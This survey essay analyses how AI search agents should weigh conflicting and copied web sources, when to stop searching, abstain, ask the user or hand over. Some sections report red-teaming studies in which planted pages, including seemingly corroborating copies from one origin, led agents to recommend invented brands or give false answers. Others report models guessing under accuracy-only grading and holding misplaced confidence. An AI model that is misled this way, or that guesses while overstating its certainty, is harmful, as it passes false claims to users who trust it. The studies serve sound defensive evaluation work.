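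The lead also no longer summarizes all the evidence. If two sources give April 4 and none gives May 30, credence in April 4 is 0.87. If six give April 4 and four give May 30, the lead is still two but credence is only 0.70, because so much disagreement suggests that the pages are the poor kind. Heavy conflict therefore has two opposing effects on the lead the agent should require before answering. The agent needs a larger lead to reach the same credence, which raises the requirement, but each further source does less to build that lead, which lowers it.

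Malhotra and colleagues worked out which effect is stronger in a similar model. A financial adviser watches an asset move up or down, one step at a time, and must decide whether its value is rising or falling. Some assets give clear signals and others noisy ones, and the adviser doesn't know which kind this is. Observations are free but take time that the adviser could use on other assets, so the aim is to earn the most per unit of time. Using dynamic programming, Malhotra and colleagues found that the required lead should shrink when some of the assets are very hard to read, and must shrink to zero if some give no information. When the mixture contained only easy and moderately difficult assets, the required lead stayed constant or increased.

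This means that how a search agent should respond to continued conflict depends on the worst sources it might be dealing with. If the pages could all be worthless, perhaps because nobody recorded the fact, the agent should become more willing to stop as ties accumulate. If the pages are merely of mixed quality, it may need to keep searching until one answer has a larger lead. The adviser's situation is closer to that of a service with a long queue of questions and a fixed amount of computing power than to that of an agent with one question and a price per search.

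### When the options may be equally good

Long indecision can also suggest that the choice hardly matters. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) compares two models of a person choosing between two items from noisy signals of their value. In one model, the person knows how much better the better item is, but not which item it is, so the lead in evidence needed to stop and choose is constant, as in Wald's test. In the other, the person doesn't know the size of the difference, and the lead needed eventually shrinks to zero.

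The models differ in how the person should interpret a long tie. If one item is certainly better by a known amount, balanced signals must be noise, and the person is effectively back at the start. If the difference is unknown, balanced signals suggest that the items are nearly equal, so choosing the wrong one would cost little. More signals would also change the person's mind less, because the estimates already rest on a lot of data. Uncertainty about the value of each item after time *t* is

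σₜ² = 1 / ( 1/σ₀² + *t*/α² )

where σ₀² is the variance of the person's initial beliefs and α measures the noise in the signals. For long decisions the required lead is roughly σₜ² / 2*c*, with *c* now the cost per unit of time. If σ₀ and α are both 1 and *c* is 0.05, the required lead is about 1.0 at time 9 and 0.5 at time 19. The decline need not be steady early on. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the required gap between the two estimated values always falls, but the required lead in raw evidence can rise for a while before it shrinks.

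This model suits a request for a recommendation. If a user asks which of two laptops to buy and twenty reviews split evenly, the laptops are probably about equally good, and the agent should pick one or say they differ little. The model doesn't suit the *Prison Break* question, because only one of the two dates is right, even if twenty pages split evenly between them. There, the agent knows what is at stake and is unsure only of how accurate its sources are.

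Fudenberg and colleagues discuss earlier work on that combination, by Bather in 1962 and Drugowitsch and colleagues in 2012. The required lead shrinks to zero here too, because a long tie suggests that the signals are too weak to settle the matter. But it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*t* instead of 1/*t*. Late in a search, the required lead falls to a tenth only after the agent has searched about a hundred times as long, compared with ten times for the laptops. This result assumes the signals might be arbitrarily weak. An agent that was sure its pages were right at least 60% of the time would still gain 0.10 from a tie-breaker, so it should never stop at a tie if the penalty for each search is smaller than that.

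The two models also differ in how accuracy should vary with search length. With a constant required lead, long and short searches are equally accurate (94.1% in the earlier example). When the size of the difference is unknown, Fudenberg and colleagues show that slower decisions are less accurate on average across many choices, even when the person stops optimally. This is partly because harder choices take longer. So in records of search agents, long runs could end in more wrong answers even if every additional search had helped. To find out whether searching helped, researchers would have to vary the number of searches on the same questions.

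### What actual searches change

All of these rules start from the agent's credence, and models may report it badly. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, asked a language model how confident it was that it could answer questions about obscure facts from memory. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error that large could lead an agent to search when it should answer, or answer when it should search, at almost any threshold. A correction fitted on separate questions reduced the gap to 0.029. Using a credence seems to be easier than producing one. In a puzzle where one of several boxes holds a prize and checking a box reduces its value, Ding and colleagues found that even a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, could follow the optimal policy when given the probabilities.

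Wald's test also assumes that each source is an independent draw from the same distribution. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies Bayesian stopping to tests of language models, where an evaluator can come close to meeting that assumption by shuffling the questions. A search agent can't sample web pages at random. It sees the highest-ranked pages first, so later results may differ systematically from earlier ones. The agent's own queries matter even more. If it searches for "Prison Break April 4 premiere", it will probably find pages that mention April 4, and their agreement reflects the query more than the actual premiere date. An agent that treated each page as an independent step of ln 4 would reach its required lead too soon.

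Choosing queries also means choosing which kind of source to consult next, and under some conditions this choice doesn't depend on when the agent will stop. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2021) gives the example of a governor who wants to know the total number of cases in an outbreak and can test in several cities. Under certain conditions on the governor's initial beliefs, the best plan for problems of this form is to start with the most informative city and add others at fixed times, whatever the results so far. Otherwise, the best choice of sources generally depends on when the agent is likely to stop and what the decision is worth.

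Conflicting sources for a single fact are a case where the results should affect the choice. Suppose an ordinary page costs 0.05, and the agent can also consult the broadcaster's schedule, which costs 0.10 and is right 95% of the time. After one ordinary page, answering immediately scores 0.80. Going straight to the schedule and answering from it scores 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, and relying only on ordinary pages scores 0.844 at best. The agent does better still by reading a second ordinary page and consulting the schedule only if the two disagree:

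0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × (0.95 − 0.10) − 0.05 = 0.862

This is the simplest form of escalating verification. Here it is only slightly better than going straight to the schedule, and it would lose that advantage if checking ordinary pages took much more effort or checking the schedule took much less.

Finally, someone has to state the cost of a search. If a right answer is worth one dollar more than a wrong one, the threshold of 0.073 means that a second source is worth reading when a search costs less than about seven cents. If a right answer is worth a thousand dollars more, the limit is about 73 dollars. A search agent rarely knows how much a right answer is worth, and the user's waiting time is harder to price than the search fee. Ding and colleagues express the cost as a percentage of the final reward, which is sometimes easier to judge. On that scale, the agent should read the second *Prison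 Break* source if each search reduces the reward by less than about 8.5%.

Without a stated cost, an agent's decision to stop is also hard to fault. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), an earlier version of the paper by Fudenberg and colleagues, proves that if the cost of searching can vary freely over time, any rule for how far ahead one answer must be before the agent stops is optimal for some cost function. The theory makes firmer predictions when every search costs the same. For example, with sources of known and equal reliability, no constant cost could justify an agent that keeps searching when two sources agree but stops when they disagree.

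## Independent sources and repeated claims

The required lead in Wald's test is measured in independent sources. But many of the pages in an agent's transcript may be echoes, which are pages that repeat another page's claim and add no independent evidence.

Suppose eight pages give April 4 in the *Prison Break* question. If they are independent and each is right with probability 0.8, each page multiplies the odds by 4, so the combined odds for April 4 are 4⁸ to 1, or 65,536 to 1. If all eight copied a single source that is right with probability 0.8, they are all right or all wrong, and the odds are only 4 to 1.

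Now a ninth page, independent and of the same quality, gives May 30, which divides the odds by 4. The page count is eight to one whether the first eight pages are independent or copies. If they are independent, the odds still favor April 4 by 16,384 to 1, and another search would be pointless. If they are copies, the odds are even, and a tie-breaker would be worth 0.30, as it was when two single pages disagreed.

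Counting pages can also make lopsided evidence look balanced. If four independent pages give April 4 and four copies of one source give May 30, the page count is tied, but the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of April 4. An agent that counted pages would keep searching when it didn't need to.

### What makes origins independent

The origin of a claim is the observation or record from which it first spread. Two pages have independent origins if their claims trace back to different observations or records, and neither the origins nor the pages copied from each other. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write π(*p*) for the origin of a route *p* by which an agent reaches some evidence. If *P* is the set of routes, the number of routes is |*P*|, and the number of origins is the number of different values that π takes on *P*. Only the number of origins belongs in the calculation of odds.

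Sources with separate origins can still share errors. For example, two medical papers with different authors may have used the same patient data. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) therefore distinguishes the ancestry of evidence from how strongly shared ancestry makes pieces of evidence statistically dependent.

Dependence can also be partial. Three listings sites might take a date from one press release, and each might mistype it. Their agreement makes a typing error unlikely but can't correct an error in the press release. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what such reports are worth when each is right 65% of the time. In the table, dependence is the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is. The other columns are in units of one independent report.

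| Dependence | Second agreeing report adds | Third agreeing report adds | Value of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

At a dependence of 0.3, the shared source is right 74.9% of the time. Even an unlimited number of reports could only reveal what that source said, which provides as much evidence as about 1.77 independent reports. The first three reports therefore supply nearly all the evidence the source can provide.

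Agents often don't know whether pages are copies, but agreement between pages is some evidence that they are. Suppose an agent considers it equally likely that the eight April 4 pages are independent or that they all copy one source. Eight independent pages, each right 80% of the time, would agree 17% of the time, whereas copies would always agree. After seeing them agree, the agent should put the chance of copying at 86% and its credence in April 4 at only 0.83. One independent page for May 30 would lower that credence to 0.55, and a further source would then be worth about 0.25.

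Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. But to use this evidence, an agent has to know which answers are wrong. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) points out that this approach is circular when the copies are in the majority. Their answer then looks correct, so the agent sees no shared mistakes and does not discount them. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, list more direct clues: links and quotations show who copied whom, publication dates show the direction of copying, and similar wording suggests copying when no link remains. Any of these clues can be missing or misleading.

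### Whether models discount echoes

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models strongly discount exact repetitions. Paraphrases are harder to recognize as copies. Deep research agents treat paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support, according to Yang and colleagues' account of *Evidence Laundering* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Zhou and colleagues reduced the effect with a filter that merges pages sharing the same underlying template. The filter works only if the copies resemble each other and the agent has already retrieved them, so it can correct the count of independent sources but can't supply missing evidence.

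*LaunderBench* measures a closely related failure. Jiao and colleagues gave twelve models sets of five pages about fictional claims. In 100 of these sets, all five pages traced back to a single weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established fact in 96 of those sets and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

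Those models might have been reacting to the weak wording of the original page rather than to the copying. To test this, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only two citations, so that the pages traced back to either one source or two. The table shows how often some of the models called the claim established.

| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
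|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| o3 | 12 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Only the first three responded strongly to the citations, so Sonnet's perfect score on the earlier test depended heavily on how the weak origin was worded. These models answered from a fixed set of pages, so the test shows how they weigh repeated claims but not whether they would search further.

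The strongest models can now calculate how much weight to give repeated claims when they are told how dependent the reports are. Shao and colleagues described two sources that each issued three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the correct probability, to within 0.001, in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Three fully dependent reports should count as one independent report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9 and GPT-6 Luna as only 0.12. An agent on the web must work out the dependence for itself, which is harder.

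An instruction to count each source once can also make models' probabilities less accurate. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This made Opus and Sol discard good evidence when reports from the same source erred independently, raising the average squared error in their probabilities by 0.044. But the instruction reduced Haiku's error by 0.030 when the reports were fully dependent.

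### Balanced evidence in *GraphEcho*

In *GraphEcho*, Wang and colleagues let agents gather the evidence themselves. They created 800 fictional claims in fields such as biomedicine and economics, each with a pool of supporting and refuting observations. An agent moves through a network of linked items, reading one at a time, and can stop at any point within a limit of six moves. Several items may report the same observation. The correct verdict depends on the balance of supporting and refuting observations in the whole network, with each observation counted once regardless of how many items report it.

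| Supporting evidence | Refuting evidence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One origin, one route | One origin, one route | Mixed |
| One origin, five routes | One origin, one route | Mixed |
| Five origins, one route each | One origin, one route | Supported |

Wang and colleagues tested three small Qwen3 models and GPT-5-mini, all from 2025. The second row has more routes than the first but no more evidence. In all four models, the extra routes increased the share of moves that returned to an origin already seen, by 5.8 to 38.8 percentage points. Accuracy rose in two models and fell in the other two.

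GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 62 points, and the share of origins it reached fell by 31 points. There were only two origins, so a run that missed one reached only half of them, and a 31-point fall means that the share of runs missing one rose by about 62 points. The model's errors thus seem to come mostly from failing to reach the other side of the conflict. When Wang and colleagues instead showed it all the evidence at once, the extra routes never changed its verdict to "supported", although they raised the probability it gave the claim by 5.5 points.

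In the last two rows, counting origins correctly isn't enough for an agent to decide whether to stop. Suppose it has found one supporting origin and one refuting origin. In the second row, no other origins exist, so "mixed" is correct. In the third row, four supporting origins remain unseen, and the correct verdict is "supported". Because the evidence found so far is equally balanced in both cases, the agent also needs some idea of what remains to be found.

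Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. They rewarded correct verdicts, accurate counts of origins and reaching distinct origins. They penalized repeat visits and, to a small degree, the number of moves. Accuracy rose by 41.5 points and the share of repeat visits fell by 36.9. But the trained agent usually stopped after about two moves. In the third row it reached about a third of the six origins, whereas the untrained model had reached more than four-fifths.

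Stopping after two origins suits this test because three of the four conditions used to score the agent had only two. The gain in accuracy may therefore come partly from a habit that would fail where there is more evidence to find. On real scientific claims, the trained agent again made fewer repeat visits, but its accuracy was 3.6 points lower than the untrained model's. That test had only one origin per claim, so it couldn't show whether the agent would miss others. These results all come from a single training run.

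An untrained agent did almost as well as a trained one when routes with the same origin were merged before it started. On the fictional claims, accuracy was 83% with merging, 87% with training and 43% with neither. Merging also let the untrained agent reach 96% of the origins, while the trained agent reached 80%. On the open web, though, someone would first have to work out which pages share an origin.

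### The corroboration trap

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, studied false claims with increasingly convincing support. Ten models answered 120 shopping questions by searching about 72,000 real web pages, to which the researchers had added 770 false pages about invented brands. The number of false pages and the underlying claims stayed the same across three levels:

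- **Level 1:** pages assert the claim directly, with little support.
- **Level 2:** the claim appears within otherwise plausible material, such as a buying guide.
- **Level 3:** several pages of different kinds appear to corroborate the claim.

At the third level, the apparent corroboration all comes from one origin. Models became worse at recognizing false evidence as its support looked more credible, which Bi and colleagues call the "corroboration trap." On a scale from 0 to 2, average recognition fell from 1.02 at the first level to 0.33 at the third. A prompt that told agents to be cautious and verify important claims raised these scores, but they still fell by 0.51 between the first level and the third. Some models did better at higher levels, so the levels aren't a strict ranking of difficulty.

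Bi and colleagues also recorded whether agents made an independent check, which meant searching for independent evidence about the invented brand and then opening a page that was new to them and not one of the planted ones. Among runs that encountered a false claim, about 2% included such a check under the ordinary prompt, compared with 17% under the cautious prompt. The rate under the cautious prompt was almost the same at every level, but the share of cautious agents that ended up recommending an invented brand rose from 28.6% to 36.3% and then 38.6%. A decline in checking therefore can't explain the worse results at higher levels.

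Some agents visibly accepted a false claim and then made an independent check. Under the cautious prompt, these agents dropped the invented brand after checking in 9 of 11 runs (81.8%) at the first level, 6 of 9 (66.7%) at the second and 2 of 3 (66.7%) at the third. With so few runs, this is weak evidence that checks become less effective at higher levels. It is clearer that such cases were rare. There were 23 in 3,600 cautious runs, although in many of those runs the agent never encountered a false claim, and one model's records didn't show whether it had accepted one.

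### Reaching a new origin

Extra searching is a poor substitute for checking an independent source. The cautious prompt led GPT-5.6 Sol to make about three more searches or page reads per question, but the share of runs in which it recommended an invented brand barely changed: 33.3% with either prompt at the first level, 47.6% against 49.2% at the second, and 46.8% against 42.9% at the third. Kimi K3 made about two more, and its rate fell at every level, from 37.5% to 10.9% at the first. Bi and colleagues also compared two models with a version limited to one search. The models that could search repeatedly recommended fewer invented brands, even under the ordinary prompt, when independent checks were rare. Perhaps the extra searches turned up genuine products to recommend instead.

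The earlier calculation shows how much a search's value depends on its chance of finding a new origin. Suppose the *Prison Break* agent has one origin for each date, and its next search has probability *s* of reaching a third origin that is right 80% of the time. Otherwise the search returns an echo, which the agent recognizes and ignores. If the agent looks only one step ahead, the search is worth 0.30*s*. With a penalty of 0.05 for searching, the agent should search only if *s* is above one in six.

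An echo does more damage when the agent fails to recognize it. At that cost, the agent should stop searching when one date is two sources ahead. Two unnoticed echoes of the April 4 page would create that lead and raise the agent's credence in that date to 0.94, although its chance of being right would still be 0.50.

Searches that return only echoes are evidence that *s* is low. If the agent starts out considering every value of *s* from 0 to 1 equally likely, its estimate after *n* such searches in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). If the search cost is 0.05 and the agent looks only one step ahead, continuing and stopping are equally good after four such searches, and it should stop after five. This partly resolves the ambiguity in *GraphEcho*, where the two networks look alike when the agent has one origin on each side. Further moves can reach new support in one network but yield only echoes in the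 other.

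## Stopping with the conflict unresolved

An agent that stops searching after five results that only repeat earlier sources still has one original source for each *Prison Break* date. It could pick a date, report both, decline to answer (abstain), ask the user, or hand the question to a person or a stronger model.

| Response | Conflict it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report both sides | Informed people disagree, or similar sources give different values | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes |
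| Abstain | No source within reach could settle the question | The coordinates of Atlantis |
| Ask the user | The sources answer different readings of the question | The capital of "Georgia", a country and a US state |
| Hand over | Settling the question takes skill or access that the agent lacks | A date recorded only in a broadcaster's private files |

When two similar sources give different dates, naming both dates and their sources usually helps the user more than just saying "I don't know". Asking the user wouldn't help, since they presumably don't know the date either. Even when a question has several readings, Cattan and colleagues prefer one reply that covers them to a clarifying question. If someone asks what "CI" means in policing, for example, one sentence can give both "confidential informant" and "circle inspector". Asking makes more sense when there are many readings or when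 later searches depend on choosing the right one.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and abstaining earns 0. If the agent's credence in its leading answer is *b*, answering has an expected score of *b* − (1 − *b*)λ. The agent should answer only if this is above zero, which rearranges to

*b* > λ / (1 + λ)

The resources the agent has already used on searching don't matter, because it can't recover them whether it stops or continues. The table applies the rule to three credences from the *Prison Break* example: 0.50 after a tie, 0.80 when one date is ahead by one source, and 0.94 when it is ahead by two.

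| Penalty λ | Threshold | Expected score at 0.50 | At 0.80 | At 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −4.00 | −1.00 | 0.41 |

When the evidence is split evenly between two dates, the agent should guess if there is no penalty for wrong answers and abstain if the penalty, λ, is above 1. At exactly 1, guessing and abstaining are equally good. If three dates have equal support, the agent's credence in each is a third, so it should abstain even when λ is 1.

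The penalty also changes which searches are worthwhile. When λ is 9, breaking the tie with one ordinary source raises credence only to 0.80, so the agent would still abstain and the source is worth nothing by itself. Checking two such sources is worth 0.28 before any deduction for searching, because they agree 68% of the time and the agent could then answer. Checking the broadcaster's schedule, which is right 95% of the time, is worth 0.50. A high penalty therefore strengthens the case for checking a better source, and for abstaining if none is available.

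If the agent's alternative to answering is worth *h* rather than 0, the threshold becomes (λ + *h*) / (1 + λ). Suppose λ is 1 and the user values a reply that names both dates at 0.4. The threshold is then 0.70, so the agent should report both dates after a tie but give a single date after a tie-breaker.

### Grading that rewards guesses

Most tests of language models set λ to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such tests encourage models to guess, because a guess might earn a point and an abstention can't. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Search doesn't remove this incentive. An agent whose searches end in an even split earns half a point on average by picking a date and nothing by admitting it is unsure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) makes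 a similar objection to right-or-wrong rewards in training.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

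The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a penalty equivalent to 1, the same procedure raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, an improvement in reliability that a developer looking only at accuracy would have missed.

### Asking the user

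*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 deliberate ambiguities. One question refers to a game by the studio Pathea that "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. An agent that picks the wrong game will look up the wrong publisher in the next step without any sign of an error. If the agent asks, a simulated user names the award, which identifies the game.

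The researchers compared nine models on 146 ambiguous steps that all of them reached, and grouped the attempts by what the agent did:

| What the agent did | Steps passed, average of nine models |
|---|---|
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

Agents that searched more before guessing did worse in eight of the nine models, although the gap was small in several. The exception was MiniMax-M2.7, where they did slightly better (51.5% against 50.0%). This suggests that more searching was a poor way to resolve the conflict. Both games had won awards, so further pages could only confirm that both fit. The result doesn't prove that the extra searches did harm, because agents may have searched longer on harder steps.

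The advantage of asking comes partly from the test's design. Tao and colleagues kept only ambiguities that a single clue could resolve, and their simulated user supplies the clue whenever the agent asks a suitable question. Real users may not know the answer or may resent the interruption. Still, the gap of about 40 points is large enough that asking could be worthwhile even if it caused considerable inconvenience. Most of the models asked too rarely to benefit. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched and then asked on 55% of the steps, Claude Opus 4.7 on 31% and Hunyuan 3.0 on 23%.

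Agents were often better at noticing a problem when the question contained a false detail than when several candidates fit the question. Tao and colleagues suggest that a false detail visibly contradicts what the agent finds, whereas each of several candidates looks fine by itself. The contradiction may therefore help an agent realize that it should ask for clarification.

### Evidence that a question has no answer

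Some questions have no answer, so asking the user to clarify them doesn't help. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverSearchQA, which contains 594 answerable questions and 594 that a model should not answer as asked, either because the answer is unknown or because the question assumes something false or lacks necessary context. On the second group, a model succeeds if it declines, asks for clarification or points out the problem.

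Across nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, adding a search tool raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the share of unanswerable questions handled correctly from 54.7% to 47.7%. When asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi K2 without search replied that there were none. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

The search results mattered a great deal. Xie and colleagues had a language model label each retrieved document as negative if it indicated that the question couldn't be answered, and positive if it seemed to support an answer. They then grouped the unanswerable questions by the mix of documents that six models had retrieved.

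| Documents retrieved | Correct abstentions, range across six models |
|---|---|
| Only positive | 16–20% |
| Both, with at least as many positive | 36–57% |
| Both, with more negative | 72–84% |
| Only negative | 89–99% |

The middle rows show conflicts over whether an answer exists, and the models mostly went with the majority. Following the majority is risky here because people write far more about what they know than about what nobody knows. For five models with published counts, only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions were negative. One careful page explaining that Atlantis has no verified location should outweigh several that speculate about where it was.

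The pattern might exaggerate the effect of negative documents, since questions that attract them may also be easier to recognize as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial negative documents per question to the collection, correct abstentions rose by only 3.6 points on average. But the search tool may have ranked many of them too low for the models to see, so the experiment is a weak test of how reading one affects a model.

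### Handing over to a stronger model

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes Bayesian Self-Escalation, a rule for a small model that can pass a task to a stronger one partway through its answer. The rule tracks *B*, the probability that the small model's finished answer will be right.

1. *B* starts at the small model's usual success rate, for example 60%.
2. Each step of writing produces a signal, such as how uncertain the model was about its next word. Past runs with known outcomes show how common that signal is in successes and in failures.
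3. The rule multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of those two frequencies. A signal twice as common in successes doubles the odds, which raises *B* from 60% to 75%.
4. The rule compares the expected cost of handing over now with that of continuing, and picks the cheaper option.

Let γ be the cost of handing over, κ the cost of each further step, *L* the cost of a wrong answer, and *q* the chance that the stronger model is right. Handing over has an expected cost of γ + (1 − *q*)*L*. If the only alternative were to finish the remaining *n* steps, at an expected cost of *n*κ + (1 − *B*)*L*, the small model should hand over when

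*B* < *q* − γ/*L* + *n*κ/*L*

Shaikh's simulation sets *q* to 0.9, γ to 0.15, *L* to 1 and κ to 0.002, with 40 steps per answer. The threshold is then about 0.83 after the first step and 0.75 at the end. This comparison hands over too early because it ignores the option of writing a little more and deciding later. The full rule includes that option:

Vₜ(*B*) = min{ γ + (1 − *q*)*L*, κ + E[ Vₜ₊₁(*B*′) ] }

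Vₜ is the lowest expected cost from step *t* onward, and *B*′ is the estimate after the next step. At the last step, the second option is to give the answer, which has an expected cost of (1 − *B*)*L*. The method is the same dynamic programming as before, with costs in place of scores. Another step adds only 0.002 to the cost and may resolve the conflict, so the full rule hands over before the end only if *B* falls below a threshold that rises from 0.02 to 0.08.

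| Policy in the simulation | Right answers | Tasks handed over | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0% | 0.080 |
| Stronger model only | 90.1% | 100% | 0.150 |
| Compare handing over with finishing | 93.4% | 68% | 0.129 |
| Full rule | 96.0% | 40% | 0.111 |

The last two policies beat the stronger model only because the simulation assumes that the stronger model fails as often on easy tasks as on hard ones. A constant threshold tuned for the simulation did almost as well as the full rule, getting 95.8% right at the same cost.

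Shaikh also tested a constant threshold on 257 programming tasks with two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the larger one solved 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7% when 37% of tasks were handed to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer. They generated slightly fewer tokens (words or parts of words) than the small model would have alone, though each token costs more to generate with the larger model. Letting the small model finish before deciding whether to hand over took about 40% more tokens for similar accuracy. Shaikh hasn't yet tested the full rule on real models.

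None of these tasks involved searching, and the simulation leaves out a difficulty with conflicting sources. A stronger model that reads the same two evenly matched pages may be no better able to choose between them, in which case *q* is only 0.50 and handing over is a waste. Handing over helps if the stronger model notices a detail that the small model missed, such as the line that gives May 30 as the season's end date, or if a person can check records that the agent can't. The rule also fails when the small model is confidently wrong. In the simulation, making 30% of failures look like successes cut accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed over less often. An agent that mistook repeated claims for independent support would have the same problem.

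### Abstaining with the answer in hand

An agent can also report uncertainty when it has already read enough to answer. If λ is 1, an agent that abstains at a credence of 0.95 gives up an expected 0.90 points. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites research in which small models abstained or erred even when they had enough material, while large models answered when they didn't have enough. These results and the negative scores of the four models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is a bigger problem than needless abstention in stronger models, at least those of late 2025.

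Abstention can also depend on how a conversation introduces a claim, not only on the evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), when the evidence was neutral, a user who insisted on the claim raised abstention by 41 points in gpt-oss and 21 in Qwen3.5, while a confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered it by 32 points in Gemma. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and the study counted "I can't confirm that" as abstention, so pressure may not explain all of the increase. Even so, a model whose abstentions shift this much with the wording isn't applying a fixed threshold to its credence.

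Prompts that encourage abstention can make models less accurate on answerable questions. When Xie and colleagues showed six models examples of questions to decline, correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 63.4%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. If both kinds of success count equally, the prompt improves overall results only when more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable. Half of OverSearchQA's questions are unanswerable, so caution raises its overall scores more than it would help a service with mostly answerable questions. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, agents that had permission to answer without evidence stopped indiscriminately.

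## Whether contradiction makes agents search longer

When two equally reliable sources disagree, a third is as useful as the first was, so a sensible agent would often keep searching. Researchers can test whether an agent does this by giving it the same question and the same true evidence twice, adding a false page the second time. If the agent notices the conflict and considers it worth resolving, it should search longer the second time.

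Four experiments from 2026 come close to this design. In one, the number of searches and page reads barely changed, and in another, searches fell by more than a third. In the other two, effort rose for some models, though possibly for reasons unrelated to contradiction.

### One false article among thousands

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, used GPT-5 to invent four worlds with their own laws, companies and news. The worlds contained 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some of them unreliable by design. Because the content was fictional, models couldn't recall the answers. As a further check, the researchers dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without tools in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

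Each search returned the titles and snippets of ten articles, and the agent could open any article in full. It had up to 100 rounds. The prompt warned that some articles might contain fabrications and told the agent to compare several sources where possible. In the altered condition, the harness placed one false article at the top of the first search's results and changed nothing else. Each model attempted every question ten times per condition.

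One question was about the maximum penalty under a fictional law. At least four articles gave $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that didn't exist and claimed the $2.5 million figure came from an earlier draft of the law. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read only that article and answered $8.7 million with a stated confidence of 90%.

| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
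|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two models got almost nothing right in either condition, so their results show little about the effect of the false article. The other four lost between 65% and 86% of their correct answers. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

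GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls (searches and article reads) per question without the false article and 6.61 with it, an increase of 2.5%. The other models' averages were also nearly constant. The limit on rounds can't explain this, because agents used few of the rounds they were allowed. But the averages could have stayed steady because some runs ended early at the false article while others continued after the agent noticed a conflict. Shah and Ozgur found many failures after only one or two calls, but also a run in which GPT-5 made 162 calls to reconstruct a timeline of regulatory changes and still got the order wrong.

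The models' stated confidence stayed high even as their accuracy fell sharply, which could explain why they didn't search more. By the rule for a single further source, an agent that is 90% sure of its answer gains nothing from a source that is right 80% of the time. If the models were as confident as they reported, they had little reason to keep searching, and their main mistake was believing the false article so firmly.

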